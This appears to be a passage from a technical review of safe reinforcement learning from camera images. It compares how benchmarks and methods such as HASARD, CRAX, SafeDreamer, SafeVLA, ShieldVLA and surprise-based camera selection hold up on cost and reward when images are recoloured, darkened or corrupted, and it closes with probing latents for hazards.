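HASARD makes its images harder at higher levels. In its Armament Burden task, the agent collects weapons and carries them to a delivery zone. At Level 1, the whole map is in plain view. Level 2 adds floor and wall textures that make the weapons harder to pick out, but it also adds obstacles and uneven terrain that block the view. From Level 1 to Level 2, PPOPID's reward falls from 9.0 to 5.5 and its cost stays at about 50. These scores can't show how much of the drop comes from the textures.

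In a separate experiment, Tomilin and colleagues used the game's labels to paint each type of object in a single fixed colour, which removes the textures, and trained PPOPID on these segmented images at Level 2. Reward rose by 21% at a similar cost. The layout was the same, so the gain must come from the easier images. But the colours also identify which pixels belong to which type of object, which helps the agent more than plain walls would. The experiment shows that the original images limit the agent's performance, but it does not isolate the textures as the reason.

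In a second experiment, they added a depth channel to the colour image in Precipice Plunge at Level 2, and reward rose by 34%. According to the paper, the agent was PPO, which ignores cost, so the result shows that distance is hard to judge from colour images but doesn't show that depth makes an agent safer. (The HASARD project site names PPOPID as the agent instead.)

Level 3 of Armament Burden adds acid pits and the decoy items mentioned earlier. None of the six algorithms learned to avoid the decoys, probably because of how the task gives reward rather than a failure of vision. The agent gets its reward on delivery, for everything it has carried, so it's hard to learn which items contributed. The agents also never learned to drop a heavy load when far from the delivery zone, which the human player did. Images therefore can't explain all of a large gap between agent and human on this task.

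At Levels 2 and 3, Remedy Rush turns off the lights at intervals, so the agent can't see the health items it wants or the harmful ones it should avoid. It can pick up night-vision goggles, which stay visible in the dark, but wearing them tints everything green. The algorithms didn't learn to look for the goggles reliably, and the project site describes a Level 3 agent that moves only while the lights are on. Moving less lowers the agent's cost by reducing its exposure to harmful items, but it also lowers its reward. The harder levels also have fewer health items and more harmful ones, so darkness accounts for only part of the fall in reward.

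PPOPID earned more reward at Level 3 when it trained on the easier levels first. With 100 million steps per level, it reached a reward of 18.8, compared with 6.7 after 300 million steps on Level 3 alone. Cost rose from 3.9 to 4.9, still within the apparent budget. The agent had learned to fetch the goggles on an easier level and kept doing it. So some of the poor performance on bad images comes from agents failing to discover during training how to deal with them.

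### CRAX: the same tasks with and without a camera

HASARD has no version without images, so it can't show how an agent would do with direct measurements. *CRAX*, which Tomilin and colleagues released in June 2026, makes that comparison. They trained PPO, PPOLag, P3O and FOCOPS on three kinds of input: a vector that includes distance readings and a compass, images from a camera on the robot (egocentric), and images from a camera outside it (allocentric). The outside camera looks down at an angle in most of the relevant tasks. FOCOPS enforces the limit by restricting each policy update. Each run lasted 500 million steps, with ten seeds per setting.

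The image-based agents received one 64×64-pixel frame at a time. During training, the software randomly shifted each frame by a few pixels, a mild form of augmentation.

No algorithm learned anything useful from images on five of the eight tasks: Humanoid Velocity, Humanoid Height, Spider Lift, Walker Pathway and Reacher Reach. PPO, which has no cost limit, also failed on them, so the cost limit can't be the main obstacle. In three of the five, the rule concerns the robot's own speed, its height or which of its feet touch the ground, so those three failures are weak evidence about whether an agent can see hazards.

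The other three tasks, Point Goal, Point Push and Point Circle, are closer to the floor robot's situation. Every algorithm earned less reward from egocentric images than from vectors, and even less from allocentric images, which come from an outside camera. With the outside camera, no algorithm learned to push the block in Point Push. Images also made the cost limit harder to meet, especially with the outside camera, and results varied more between seeds. Unlike in HASARD, the constrained agents lost reward and still didn't reliably stay within the cost limit.

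The outside camera did worse even though it can show hazards behind the robot. One possible reason is that everything is smaller in the picture, and the agent has to work out its own position and heading before it can use what it sees.

On the easiest version of Point Goal, which has 12 hazards, the vector-based PPO agent earned a reward of 36.6 with a cost of 100.4. The vector-based FOCOPS agent earned 37.2 with a cost of 25.1, just over the limit of 25. With good measurements, then, respecting the limit need not reduce reward on this task. The same algorithms can nearly solve the task without images, so the losses with images add to the task's existing difficulty.

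Even so, perception explains only part of the gap between vector and image results. A single egocentric frame doesn't show what is behind the robot, and the network in these image experiments has no memory of earlier frames, so the agent also lacks information that a better encoder could not restore.

Training settings also strongly affect results. With vector input on Point Push, reducing PPO's clip range (which limits each update) from 0.3 to 0.1 raised PPOLag's reward from 25 to 81, while cost stayed at about 25. A setting that suits one type of input better than the other could considerably change the gap between vector and image results.

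CRAX also shows how imprecise an average over a few runs can be. On its easiest level with vector input, the 95% confidence interval extended about 22% either side of the mean with five seeds, and about 40% with three. Results on HASARD may vary less between seeds, but its 21% gain from segmented images was also measured over five seeds, so that figure is approximate.

### How low can cost go from images alone?

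CRAX didn't test agents with world models, which have the best results on clean images. The agent in *SafeDreamer* trained on five image-based Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost budget of 2 instead of the usual 25. After two million steps, one version had 94.3% lower cost than LAMBDA, an earlier agent with a world model, at a similar reward. That version learns its policy from sequences that the world model generates and doesn't plan ahead when it acts.

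The same version also did well on the first level of FormulaOne, with 64-by-64 images:

| Agent | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, which ignores cost | 32.2 | 56.36 |
| SafeDreamer | 25.3 | 0.43 |

SafeDreamer reduced cost by 99% and reward by 21%. The reward figure is more informative because, in the five main tasks, the robot starts in a safe place and would have zero cost if it never moved. Low cost is therefore impressive only when the agent also reaches goals.

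The budget was 2 rather than 0 because the agent's cost predictions contain small errors. Even in a safe state, the predicted cost is slightly above zero, so a planner with a budget of zero would find no acceptable plan. A budget of 2 still leaves little room for error. One miss that adds 20 units of cost to an episode would fit within a budget of 25 but is ten times a budget of 2.

SafeDreamer also reports that cost depended strongly on the size of the latent and on training the world model to reconstruct the image, which it says suggests that modelling safety-related states more accurately leads to safer behaviour. That is a reasonable interpretation for clean images. But the images in these tasks show little besides the floor, the goal and the hazards, so reconstructing the whole image wastes little of the latent on irrelevant content. With a busy video in the background, it would waste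 more.

Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *State-Wise Safe Reinforcement Learning with Pixel Observations*, tried a different way to get close to zero cost. Their agent also learns a world model from 64-by-64 images, including a component that predicts whether a latent is safe. On top of this model, they train a barrier-like function $B$ of the latent $z$. Training pushes $B(z)$ above zero for latents labelled safe and below zero for those labelled unsafe. It also penalises actions after which $B$ is expected to fall too fast, which gives the policy a safety signal at each step.

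On six tasks from Safety Gym, the predecessor of Safety-Gymnasium, Zhan and colleagues' agent had lower cost after training than both LAMBDA and Safe SLAC. It also had lower cost during training on all but one task. Yet they say violations are unavoidable in their setup, for two reasons. The agent has a single front-facing camera, so a hazard beside or behind it may not be in the image, and the world model sometimes fails to distinguish safe images from unsafe ones. A wider view could help with the first problem, and better training with the second.

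SafeDreamer's agent had cameras facing forward and backward on its five main tasks, which may partly explain its near-zero cost. The two studies also differ in algorithm, budget and length of training, so the effect of the second camera is unknown.

In the pushing task, where the box had also blocked Safe SLAC's view, agents without a world model earned more reward than any agent with one, including Zhan and colleagues' own. The agents without a world model trained for ten times as many steps. Zhan and colleagues suspect that the world model learned poorly because the box hid so much of the view.

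### An environment for changing the picture

The scores so far come from agents that saw only familiar kinds of images. Lesy, Troch and colleagues built the Distracting Safety Gymnasium to evaluate a method for learning representations that ignore distractors. It keeps the tasks and costs of Safety-Gymnasium but lets the user change how the scene looks, so agents can be tested on unfamiliar kinds of images.

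Colours can take new values at the start of each episode and then stay fixed, or change at every time step. The user sets how fast they change and by how much. The background can be a still image or a video, including the user's own. The user also chooses which objects change colour, such as the goal, the hazards and the vases.

Choosing which objects to recolour is especially useful because a researcher can change only the hazards, then only the goal, and keep the layout and costs the same. The levels of FadingEasy don't allow this. It also matters whether the colours are fixed or changing, because lasting errors can do more harm than intermittent ones, as they did at the simulated intersection. A scene with changing colours can therefore cause fewer missed hazards than one with fixed colours, even if it looks far more chaotic to a person.

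However, recolouring becomes a corruption if it gives the goal and the hazards the same colour and nothing else distinguishes them. A background video is a more reliable test of distraction, as long as it doesn't cover or look like a hazard.

The timing of the changes also matters, because the same environment can run two different tests. Varying colours throughout training measures how well an agent learns despite distractions, while varying them only after training measures how well an agent trained on clean images copes with colour changes it hasn't seen.

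### What a clean score leaves open

Clean scores measure the starting gap. CRAX's comparison shows that image-based agents can have lower reward and higher cost even on clean images. SafeDreamer shows that the gap varies by type of agent, and that very low cost from images is possible in a familiar simulator. Without clean scores, a researcher who blurs the image and finds a cost of 40 can't tell how much of it the blur caused.

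Baseline total reward and cost don't show how often an agent fails to see a hazard. An agent with a cost of 24 might miss a hazard about once per episode, or it might see every hazard and deliberately cross the edges of a few.

The baseline also doesn't show which visual cue the agent relies on. Suppose one floor robot recognises hazards by their blue colour and another by their outline. On grey concrete, both stay within the budget and earn the same reward, so their clean scores don't distinguish them. On blue carpet, the first may drive straight through the hazards while the second goes around them.

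## Experiments that alter the images of trained agents

To test directly whether a trained agent stays safe when colours change, researchers can freeze the agent, change the colours around it, and record success and cost separately. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *SafeVLA* with a simulated household robot trained under a cost limit. The robot succeeded slightly less often, and its cost rose above the limit on its navigation task. Few other studies report both success and cost for an agent trained under a cost limit. Some combine reward and danger into one score, and others test agents that never had a cost limit.

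### A household robot in recoloured rooms

SafeVLA is a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. It controls a robot with two cameras and an arm. The robot must find a named object somewhere in a home in the navigation task, lift an object in front of it in the pick-up task, and do both in the fetch task. The model incurs cost when the robot breaks any of five rules. These cover collisions in tight corners, collisions with objects that have left its view, damage to fragile items, knocking over precariously placed objects, and contact with dangerous equipment such as a hot stove.

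Zhang and colleagues used the Lagrangian method to further train a model that had learned by imitation. They set each cost limit at 20% of the cost incurred by FLaRe, a similar model trained only for task success. In navigation, FLaRe's cost settled at about 11.6, so the limit was about 2.3. They then changed the colours, lighting or surface materials, or all three. The table lists success rate, then average cost per episode.

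| Images | Navigation | Pick-up | Fetch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.865 / 1.85 | 0.928 / 0.37 | 0.637 / 8.98 |
| New colours | 0.804 / 3.10 | 0.902 / 1.82 | 0.602 / 15.34 |
| New lighting | 0.833 / 2.49 | 0.928 / 0.69 | 0.605 / 8.52 |
| New materials | 0.839 / 2.98 | 0.916 / 0.64 | 0.653 / 8.24 |
| All together | 0.817 / 3.21 | 0.903 / 0.41 | 0.589 / 12.50 |

In navigation, each of the four image changes pushed the cost over the budget of 2.3, although none lowered the success rate by more than about six percentage points. On average, the success rate fell by 4.2 percentage points and the cost rose by 1.09, or 59%. The robot still found its object more than 80% of the time, so tracking only the success rate would have missed the rise in cost.

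New colours did the most damage in the other two tasks. In the picking-up task, they multiplied the cost by almost five, while success fell by less than three points. In the fetching task, they raised the cost by 71%. Oddly, changing everything at once did less harm in both tasks than changing colours alone. This result probably depends on the particular colours used, and some of it may be chance, since the figures have no error bars.

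Zhang and colleagues take these results as evidence that the safe behaviour generalises, and they describe the costs as contained and highly stable. The comparison with FLaRe gives them some support, since SafeVLA's worst navigation cost was 3.2, against 12.4 for FLaRe on unchanged images. But they didn't test FLaRe on the altered images, so it is unclear whether training under a limit makes a robot less sensitive to such changes. They also say the cost fell for picking up with everything changed, but it rose from 0.372 to 0.406. The natural measure for a constrained agent is its own budget, and by that measure the navigation results are poor.

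A smaller test added Gaussian noise, which randomly varies every pixel. Its scores on clean images match those from the navigation task. With the noise, success fell from 0.865 to 0.820 and cost rose from 1.85 to 2.64. Flipping the images did more harm, lowering success to 0.628 and raising cost to 3.54.

The same series also altered the written instructions. Changing their order cut success to 0.195, but cost also fell, to 1.29. A likely reason is that a robot that can't work out what to do covers less ground and comes close to fewer hazards. Zhang and colleagues saw something similar in impossible tasks, where the robot explored for a while and then often stopped.

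### ShieldVLA: a different way to train for safety

In *ShieldVLA*, Tayal and Nambi (2026) retested SafeVLA alongside their own model. They argue that a single penalty weight on cost makes a policy overly cautious where there is no danger, yet still allows occasional violations. Their training method aims to separate dangerous situations from safe ones.

It begins with labels. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, scores each training frame for several kinds of danger, such as how close the nearest obstacle is and how much room is left to manoeuvre. A weighted sum of these scores gives a severity $\rho$. The researchers then fit two numbers, $a$ and $b$, to the record of which episodes were unsafe, and convert severity into a safety margin:

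$$\hat{\ell}(o) = -(a\rho(o) + b)$$

The margin is positive for safe frames and negative for unsafe ones. A safety critic $Q^s$ then learns from these margins. Its training target is

$$(1-\gamma)\,\hat{\ell}(o) + \gamma \min\big\{\hat{\ell}(o),\; \max_{a'} Q^s(o',a')\big\}$$

where $o'$ is the next image and $a'$ the next action. Safe SLAC's cost critic adds up future costs, whereas this critic looks for the worst moment ahead. If the best route available has margins of 0.5, 0.3 and −0.2, then with $\gamma$ close to 1 the value at the start is close to −0.2, however comfortable the first two steps are. The idea comes from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory that works out from which states a system can stay safe indefinitely.

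Finally, the critic determines whether each update trains for reward or safety. The update improves only reward when $Q^s$ is above a small threshold, and only pushes the action towards a higher $Q^s$ when it is below. For the floor robot, this would mean no safety penalty on open floor and no reward signal when it is about to enter a patch. A weight on the safety updates still rises when average cost is over budget, much as $\lambda$ does, but it has no effect when $Q^s$ is above the threshold.

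### The same colours and lamps, two models

The retest used Zhang and colleagues' navigation and fetch tasks, plus a simpler task called TurtleBot-Nav, in which a small wheeled robot with a front camera drives to a red or yellow ball with an obstacle in the way. Each tenth of a second spent too close to the obstacle adds one unit of cost.

Tayal and Nambi replaced the main colour of the obstacle or scene with colours held out of training (purple, teal and dark green for the TurtleBot), made the light dim or warm, and then combined both changes. They ran 200 episodes for each variant without updating either model's weights. The changes in this table are averages over the colour, light and combined conditions.

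| Task | Model | Clean success | Clean cost | Change in success | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurtleBot-Nav | SafeVLA | 0.34 | 14.6 | −0.04 | +8.07 |
| TurtleBot-Nav | ShieldVLA | 0.54 | 6.90 | 0.00 | +1.17 |
| Household navigation | SafeVLA | 0.59 | 1.82 | −0.03 | +1.19 |
| Household navigation | ShieldVLA | 0.68 | 1.44 | 0.00 | −0.49 |
| Household fetch | SafeVLA | 0.34 | 8.98 | −0.03 | +3.05 |
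| Household fetch | ShieldVLA | 0.49 | 5.50 | −0.04 | +1.07 |

SafeVLA's cost rose by 34% to 65%, while its success barely changed. A robot losing track of hazards before it loses track of goals could produce this pattern, but the results don't establish that explanation. The household figures are also close to those in the SafeVLA paper. With new colours, for example, the navigation cost was 3.42 here and 3.10 in the paper.

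In this table, an episode counts as a success only if the robot reaches its goal without a single violation. By this measure, SafeVLA succeeded in 59% of navigation episodes on clean images, compared with 86.5% by Zhang and colleagues' looser measure. If the two sets of tests are comparable, nearly a third of the runs in which SafeVLA reached its goal included a violation. Because a new violation is enough to turn a success into a failure, the small drops in success may overstate how much worse SafeVLA got at finding its goals.

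The averages hide an interaction in ShieldVLA's TurtleBot results. New lighting lowered its cost from 6.9 to 5.7 and new colours raised it to 7.8, but together they raised it to 10.7. Testing one change at a time would have missed this. (The paper's appendix describes the combined condition as an average over the single changes, but 10.7 is higher than the cost under either kind of change, so it can't be that.)

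On the two household tasks, ShieldVLA stayed within its cost budgets of 2.32 and 8.67 under every image change, but the changes pushed SafeVLA over its limit in navigation. On TurtleBot-Nav, the cost was already more than twice the budget of 3 on clean images, and the changes raised it further.

### Why ShieldVLA held up better

Tayal and Nambi argue that an unfamiliar image lowers the safety critic's estimate, so the gate switches to recovery sooner. SafeVLA, by contrast, has a single multiplier, which reflects the costs incurred during training and can't readjust afterward.

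Both the multiplier and ShieldVLA's safety weight are fixed by the time of the test. The claim that the gate responds to a dim lamp also conflicts with the paper's description of the method. The gate decides which training update to apply, and the finished policy then runs without a critic or shield, so the gate isn't active during the test. An appendix refers to "shielding filters", so perhaps some of the tests had a critic running, but the published algorithm doesn't include one at that stage.

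A simpler possibility is that ShieldVLA learned to keep more clearance. On clean images, its navigation cost was 38% below the budget, compared with 22% for SafeVLA. Its training signal also becomes less favorable as the robot approaches an obstacle, while SafeVLA incurs a cost only after something has gone wrong. More clearance would let the robot tolerate larger errors in locating hazards.

Tayal and Nambi's comparisons use clean images, so they can't show which part of the method protects against a changed image. In one comparison, they kept the safety critic and its labels but replaced the gate with a Lagrangian-style penalty. On TurtleBot-Nav, this version had a success rate of 0.33 and a cost of 7.8, compared with 0.54 and 6.9 with the gate. SafeVLA had a success rate of 0.34 and a cost of 14.6, so most of the reduction in cost seems to come from the critic and labels, and most of the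 gain in success from the gate. Repeating this comparison in dim light would show whether the critic and labels or the gate protects against a changed image.

The drop of 0.49 is larger than the usual variation between training runs, since ShieldVLA's clean navigation cost had a standard deviation of 0.23 across three runs, but not by enough to conclude that recolouring a room makes the robot safer. The gap between the two models is better supported, because ShieldVLA had the lower cost in every task and condition.

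### Dropping the camera that disagrees

Glare and occlusion can remove hazards from the image, whereas new colours usually leave them visible. A robot with several cameras may then do best to ignore the affected one. Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025), in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, tested a way to do this on three Safety-Gymnasium tasks. In two of them, a robot drives to a goal past hazards, with a simple robot in one and a car-like robot in the other. In the third, the simple robot presses buttons. Each robot had three overlapping views: one of the whole map from above, one from its front and one from a dashboard camera.

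The agent is DreamerV3, which has a world model but no cost limit. Before each new set of images arrives, the world model predicts the latent from its memory of the past, $h_t$. After the images $x_t$ arrive, the agent infers the latent from both. The distance between the two is the surprise:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,q(z_t\mid h_t,x_t)\;\|\;p(z_t\mid h_t)\,\big]$$

This surprise is the same kind of term that Safe SLAC minimises in training. As a simplified example, suppose the latent encoded only whether a patch lies ahead, and the world model predicted a patch with 90% probability. If a clear image lowers the probability to 85%, the surprise is 0.01, but if an image full of glare lowers it to 10%, the surprise is 1.76.

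At every time step the method does the following:

1. Feed in each camera's image alone, with the others blanked out, and compute its surprise.
2. Rank the cameras from most to least surprising.
3. Go back to the full set and blank out the cameras in that order, recomputing the surprise of what remains each time.
4. Act on the latent that had the lowest surprise.

A missing image would itself be surprising to an ordinary agent, so the researchers also blank out random cameras during training. With three cameras, the ranking saves little computation compared with trying every combination, but the number of combinations doubles with each extra camera. In tests with more sensors in CARLA, a driving simulator, the ranking did about as well as trying every combination.

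Zollicoffer and colleagues compared the method with a normally trained agent, an agent trained on images with added Gaussian noise, and an agent trained with random blanking but no way to choose which camera to drop. They corrupted the views with Gaussian noise, jitter (random shifts in brightness or contrast), glare that turns the whole frame white, or occlusion that masks random regions. They report that their method kept its score most consistently across these corruptions. They single out glare and occlusion as cases it handles well, because one view becomes unreliable while the others still show the scene. That makes sense, since a white frame is easy to tell apart from what the world model predicted.

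How safe the agents were is harder to say. The paper reports their score and the ratio of score to cost, but neither the main text nor the appendix gives cost by itself. An agent with a score of 10 and a cost of 20 has a ratio of 0.5, but so does one with a score of 20 and a cost of 40, which would break a budget of 25. The ratio can even improve as the agent becomes more dangerous: a score of 30 with a cost of 50 gives 0.6. Dividing the charted scores by the charted ratios would give a rough estimate of cost at best, and only if each ratio was computed from averages. Even on the ratio, the main text calls the method "competitive" with the others, not best.

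All of these tests also left at least one camera's images unaltered. That is realistic for a muddy lens or a broken sensor, but dim lamps or a new carpet change every view at once. Which camera is unaltered also matters, because the robot can still see every hazard if it is the one above the map.

Low surprise also doesn't guarantee that an image is correct. If someone pushes a hazard into the robot's path, the image from a camera that shows it will differ from the clear floor the world model predicted, while the image from a camera stuck on an old frame will match the prediction. The method would then tend to drop the camera that shows the hazard. It would also fail to detect glare that the world model has learned to predict.

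### When there is only one camera

Zollicoffer and colleagues use a different rule for a robot with a single camera. The agent rejects an image if the world model's reconstruction error is more than five standard deviations above normal. It then acts on the world model's own prediction until an acceptable image arrives. They ran all their driving tests of this rule in CARLA and report only the driving score, which stayed higher than that of the other methods as the corruption got worse. Corrupting more of the frames generally did more harm than corrupting each frame more strongly, which fits the finding at the simulated intersection that lasting errors are worse than intermittent ones. They also applied the rule to Cosmos, a model that generates video. With corrupted input video, the rule raised a video-quality score by about 7%, but no agent had to act on the result.

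One of their side experiments is a useful warning about detectors. They trained a classifier to spot Gaussian noise and let it decide which images to reject, then compared it with a detector based on surprise. With 75% of frames corrupted, the scores were:

| Corruption | Classifier trained on Gaussian noise | Surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 572 | 242 |
| Occlusion | 484 | 276 |
| Colour fringing | −188 | 106 |
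| Jitter | −466 | 72 |
| Glare | −578 | 100 |

The classifier did far better on the corruption it was trained on, but its scores collapsed on three of the other four. The surprise detector's scores were mediocre on all five corruptions but never collapsed. Standard deviations between runs are often in the hundreds, so only large differences are informative. Without collision counts, the scores also don't show whether the agents crashed or merely failed to make progress when their scores collapsed.

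### Telling a planner how unreliable its eyes are

Rejecting an image outright wastes whatever information it still contains. Schäfers, Krale and colleagues (2026), in *Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs with Visual Observations*, instead let a planner discount the image. Their planner keeps a belief, a probability for each possible state. A separate image classifier $f$ estimates the state from the picture, and the planner combines the two:

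$$b'(s') \propto f(s'\mid o)\,\Pr(s'\mid b,a)$$

The last factor is the planner's prediction from its previous belief $b$ and its action $a$. Schäfers and colleagues also measure the classifier's uncertainty. In their threshold version, the planner discards the classifier's output when its uncertainty exceeds a set level, usually 0.1. In the weighted version, the planner mixes the output with a uniform distribution, and discards the output once uncertainty reaches 0.5.

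The difference can decide whether the floor robot takes a detour. Suppose the robot detected a patch a moment ago and estimates a 70% probability of one ahead, but the classifier outputs 10% for a blurred image, with an uncertainty of 0.4. In the example at $\lambda = 1$, driving straight scores 10 without a patch and 6 with one, and the detour scores 7.5.

| How the planner treats the image | Belief in a patch | Expected score of driving straight | Choice |
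|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts it fully | 21% | 9.2 | Straight |
| Weights it by uncertainty | 45% | 8.2 | Straight |
| Ignores it | 70% | 7.2 | Detour |

The experiments used small problems with realistic or rendered images. In one, a car has to judge a traffic light from a photograph before crossing an intersection. In another, the planner crosses a grid whose squares appear as photographs of flowers, some of them poisonous. The third problem is a frozen lake with holes, and it comes in two sizes. Images were either covered with enough black and white specks that the classifier was right only about 40% of the time, or replaced with pure noise. The share of images affected also varied.

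As the share of noisy images grew, the returns of all three versions of the planner (with and without the uncertainty measures) fell more slowly than those of the competing methods, which included deep reinforcement learning agents. On the flower grid and the lake, all three versions also beat a planner that ignored images, except when almost every image was noisy. Some of the competing methods ended up worse than the planner that ignored images, so continuing to treat bad images as reliable can be worse than having no images.

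The exception was the intersection, where all three versions lost more than elsewhere. The classifier was often confidently wrong about noisy traffic lights, so the uncertainty measures didn't flag its mistakes. A stricter threshold helped there at high noise but hurt on the flower grid, where even an uncertain guess narrowed down the options. Caution also slightly lowered returns on clean images. At the intersection, the planner that always trusted its classifier had a return of −3.57, the threshold version −4.47, and the planner that ignored images −15.4.

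None of these experiments has a cost limit. Instead, danger lowers the reward, or the episode ends when the agent falls into a hole. At the intersection, waiting one step has a reward of −1 and crossing on red has a reward of −100, so a lower average return could reflect either longer waits or more dangerous driving. Ignoring discounting, a drop of 10 could mean that the car waits ten more steps per episode or that it runs a red light in one episode out of ten.

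The researchers also put the same share of noisy images into the data the planner used, so it could account for frequent classifier errors. A robot in a building that had just filled with fog would not have this advantage.

### Fog, storms and night driving

Driving studies more often count collisions separately, because simulators record them anyway. *WZPlanner* (2026) tests four methods on 76 road-work scenarios in CARLA, each run on a clear day, in fog at dusk and in a storm at night, for a total of 228 routes per method. It reports success rate, collision count and a driving score for each kind of weather. The driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for infractions, so it mixes progress with danger much as the score-to-cost ratio does. With all weather pooled, a planner that uses a camera and lidar has the highest driving score, but another method, SimLingo,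 has the highest success rate.

Repeating the same scenarios in each weather condition is a strong design because it keeps the layout fixed, but it doesn't isolate one visual factor, since dusk and fog appear together. An agent can also have few collisions because it drove less, so the collision count should be read alongside route completion. Without a collision budget, the count can show that one method is safer than another, but not that either is safe enough.

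*Adding Thermal Awareness to Visual Systems in Real-Time via Distilled Diffusion Models* (2026) separates the outcomes further, into success rate, collisions per route and lane infractions per route. It tests a frozen driving policy in CARLA in heavy fog and in night glare, in one town the policy trained in and one it didn't. It compares the policy using ordinary colour images with the same policy using an added component that supplies thermal information. The component improved safety in both towns and both conditions. Both versions were tested in the same conditions, so the results show how much the component helps but not how much harm the fog or glare does.

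### Reward and cost side by side

Of these designs, only SafeVLA and ShieldVLA used a cost limit in training. Changes are relative to results on clean images unless the table is marked otherwise, and each range runs from the lowest task average to the highest.

| Design | Visual change | Effect on reward or success | Effect on cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeVLA, tested by Zhang and colleagues | Colour, light, materials, all together | Success down 0.015 to 0.042 | Up 0.52 to 2.16 |
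| SafeVLA, tested by Zhang and colleagues | Gaussian noise | Success down 0.045 | Up 0.79 |
| SafeVLA, tested by Tayal and Nambi | Colour, light, both | Violation-free success down 0.03 to 0.04 | Up 1.19 to 8.07 |
| ShieldVLA, tested by Tayal and Nambi | Colour, light, both | Violation-free success unchanged to down 0.04 | Down 0.49 to up 1.17 |
| SafeVLA and ShieldVLA | Blur, glare, occlusion | Not tested | Not tested |
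| Camera selection by Zollicoffer and colleagues | Noise, jitter, glare, occlusion, with one camera clean | Score held up better than in other agents | Not reported separately |
| Single-camera rejection by Zollicoffer and colleagues | Noise, colour fringing, jitter, glare, occlusion | Driving score held up better than in other agents | Not reported |
| Belief planner by Schäfers and colleagues | Black and white specks, pure noise | Return fell more slowly than in other agents | No separate cost |
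| Four driving methods in *WZPlanner* | Fog at dusk, storm at night | Success reported by weather | Collisions counted by weather, no budget |
| Driving policy with added thermal information | Heavy fog, night glare | Success compared with and without the component | Safer with the component than without, no budget |

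## Looking inside the models: is the hazard unseen, or seen and ignored?

When Zhang and colleagues recoloured the rooms, SafeVLA's cost rose while its success rate barely changed. The encoder may have dropped some hazards from the latent, leaving the policy nothing to react to, or the latent may have contained the hazards and the policy gave them too little weight. Reward and cost look the same in both cases, but the fixes differ, because retraining the encoder doesn't help a policy that already has the information and doesn't act on it.

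### Probing the latent and changing the hazard

Probing tests whether the latent contains the hazard. A researcher freezes the trained network, runs it on many scenes, saves the latent $z$ from each, and labels each scene by whether a hazard is present. A simple classifier, the probe, then learns to recover the label from the latent. The usual choice is linear:

$$\hat{p}(\text{hazard}\mid z) = \sigma(w^\top z + b)$$

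Training adjusts only $w$ and $b$, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. For the floor robot, the data might be 1,000 latents from images with a blue patch ahead and 1,000 from images without one, with some of each held back for testing. A common measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the probe gives a random hazard scene a higher score than a random clear scene. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

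A high probe score proves that the information is in the latent and easy to extract, but not that the policy uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for examining neural networks, points out that a representation can contain leftovers from earlier processing that the rest of the network never uses. A low score is harder to interpret, because the hazard may be absent or the probe may be too simple to find it. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes the risk that a more powerful probe may work out features that the network doesn't use.

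To find out whether the hazard affects the action, the researcher has to change the hazard and keep everything else the same. Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, call this effect action authority. In slightly simplified notation, it is

$$\Delta = D\big(q(\cdot\mid o_1, v),\; q(\cdot\mid o_0, v)\big)$$

where $o_1$ and $o_0$ are images with and without the hazard, $v$ is the vehicle's recent motion, $q$ is the distribution of planned trajectories, and $D$ measures how much two distributions differ. If $\Delta$ is clearly above zero, something about the hazard reached the policy, though the reaction may still be too weak or in the wrong direction. If $\Delta$ is near zero, the encoder may have dropped the hazard, the policy may have disregarded it, or the route may have been clear of it anyway.

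Running both tests on the same scenes helps locate the fault. If the probe detects the hazard but the action stays the same on a route that leads into it, this suggests the policy is at fault. The best evidence that the encoder is at fault is a pair of images that differ only in the hazard and produce almost the same latent, because later components then have almost no information to distinguish them.

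Probe scores can overstate or understate how much a network relies on a piece of information. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines networks that count objects in images. In the middle layers, replacing the vectors for the objects with vectors from another image changed the network's answer, even though a probe could recover little about the count. In the final layer, a probe could recover the count from the object vectors, but replacing them no longer changed the answer. In *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026), four versions of a world model had probe scores within 0.03 of each other (in $R^2$, where 1 is perfect), but their success rates on a pushing task ranged from 49% to 93%.

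### A visible block that the latent leaves out

In November 2026, Mootz and colleagues ran a test that isolates the encoder. A planner steers a ball through a U-shaped maze to a goal, with one block placed at random in each episode. The encoder receives two consecutive 64-by-64 images plus the ball's position and velocity. The walls never move, so the ball's position is enough to avoid them, but only the images show the block. A safety filter checks each proposed action and brakes the ball if it rejects one.

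They compared three ways of building the filter:

- The planner latent comes from a world model trained without safety labels, and a classifier on top of it learns which actions are unsafe.
- The jointly trained latent comes from the same kind of world model, with prediction of the safety labels added to its training.
- The safety latent comes from a separate, smaller encoder trained only on the safety labels. The planner keeps using the original world model.

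Overlap is the share of safe logged actions that fall in the same cell (a group of similar latents and actions) as an unsafe one. To refuse the unsafe action, a filter that makes one decision per cell must also refuse the safe ones. The trained filters can make finer distinctions, and the researchers set each filter to accept about 2% of unsafe actions.

| | Planner latent | Jointly trained latent | Safety latent |
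|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 0.96–0.97 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.44–0.46 |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| Unsafe actions accepted, all kinds | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Unsafe actions accepted, caused by the block | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Scene pairs told apart | 0% | 10% | 86% |
| Reachable goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |

The scene pairs show why the planner latent does badly. In each of 600 pairs, the ball, goal and action are the same, but the block's position makes the action unsafe in one scene and safe in the other. The planner latents for the two scenes were almost identical, typically about a hundred-thousandth as far apart as those of unrelated scenes. The filter using these latents made the same decision for both scenes in every pair. Mootz and colleagues had analysed in theory how two physical states can collapse into one latent. Here, that happened even though the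 difference between the states was plainly visible in the images.

The filter on the planner latent still met its 2% target, with an overall error rate of 1.8%, but it accepted 15.3% of the actions that were unsafe because of the block. As with a cost budget, an average can meet its target despite poor performance in a rarer case.

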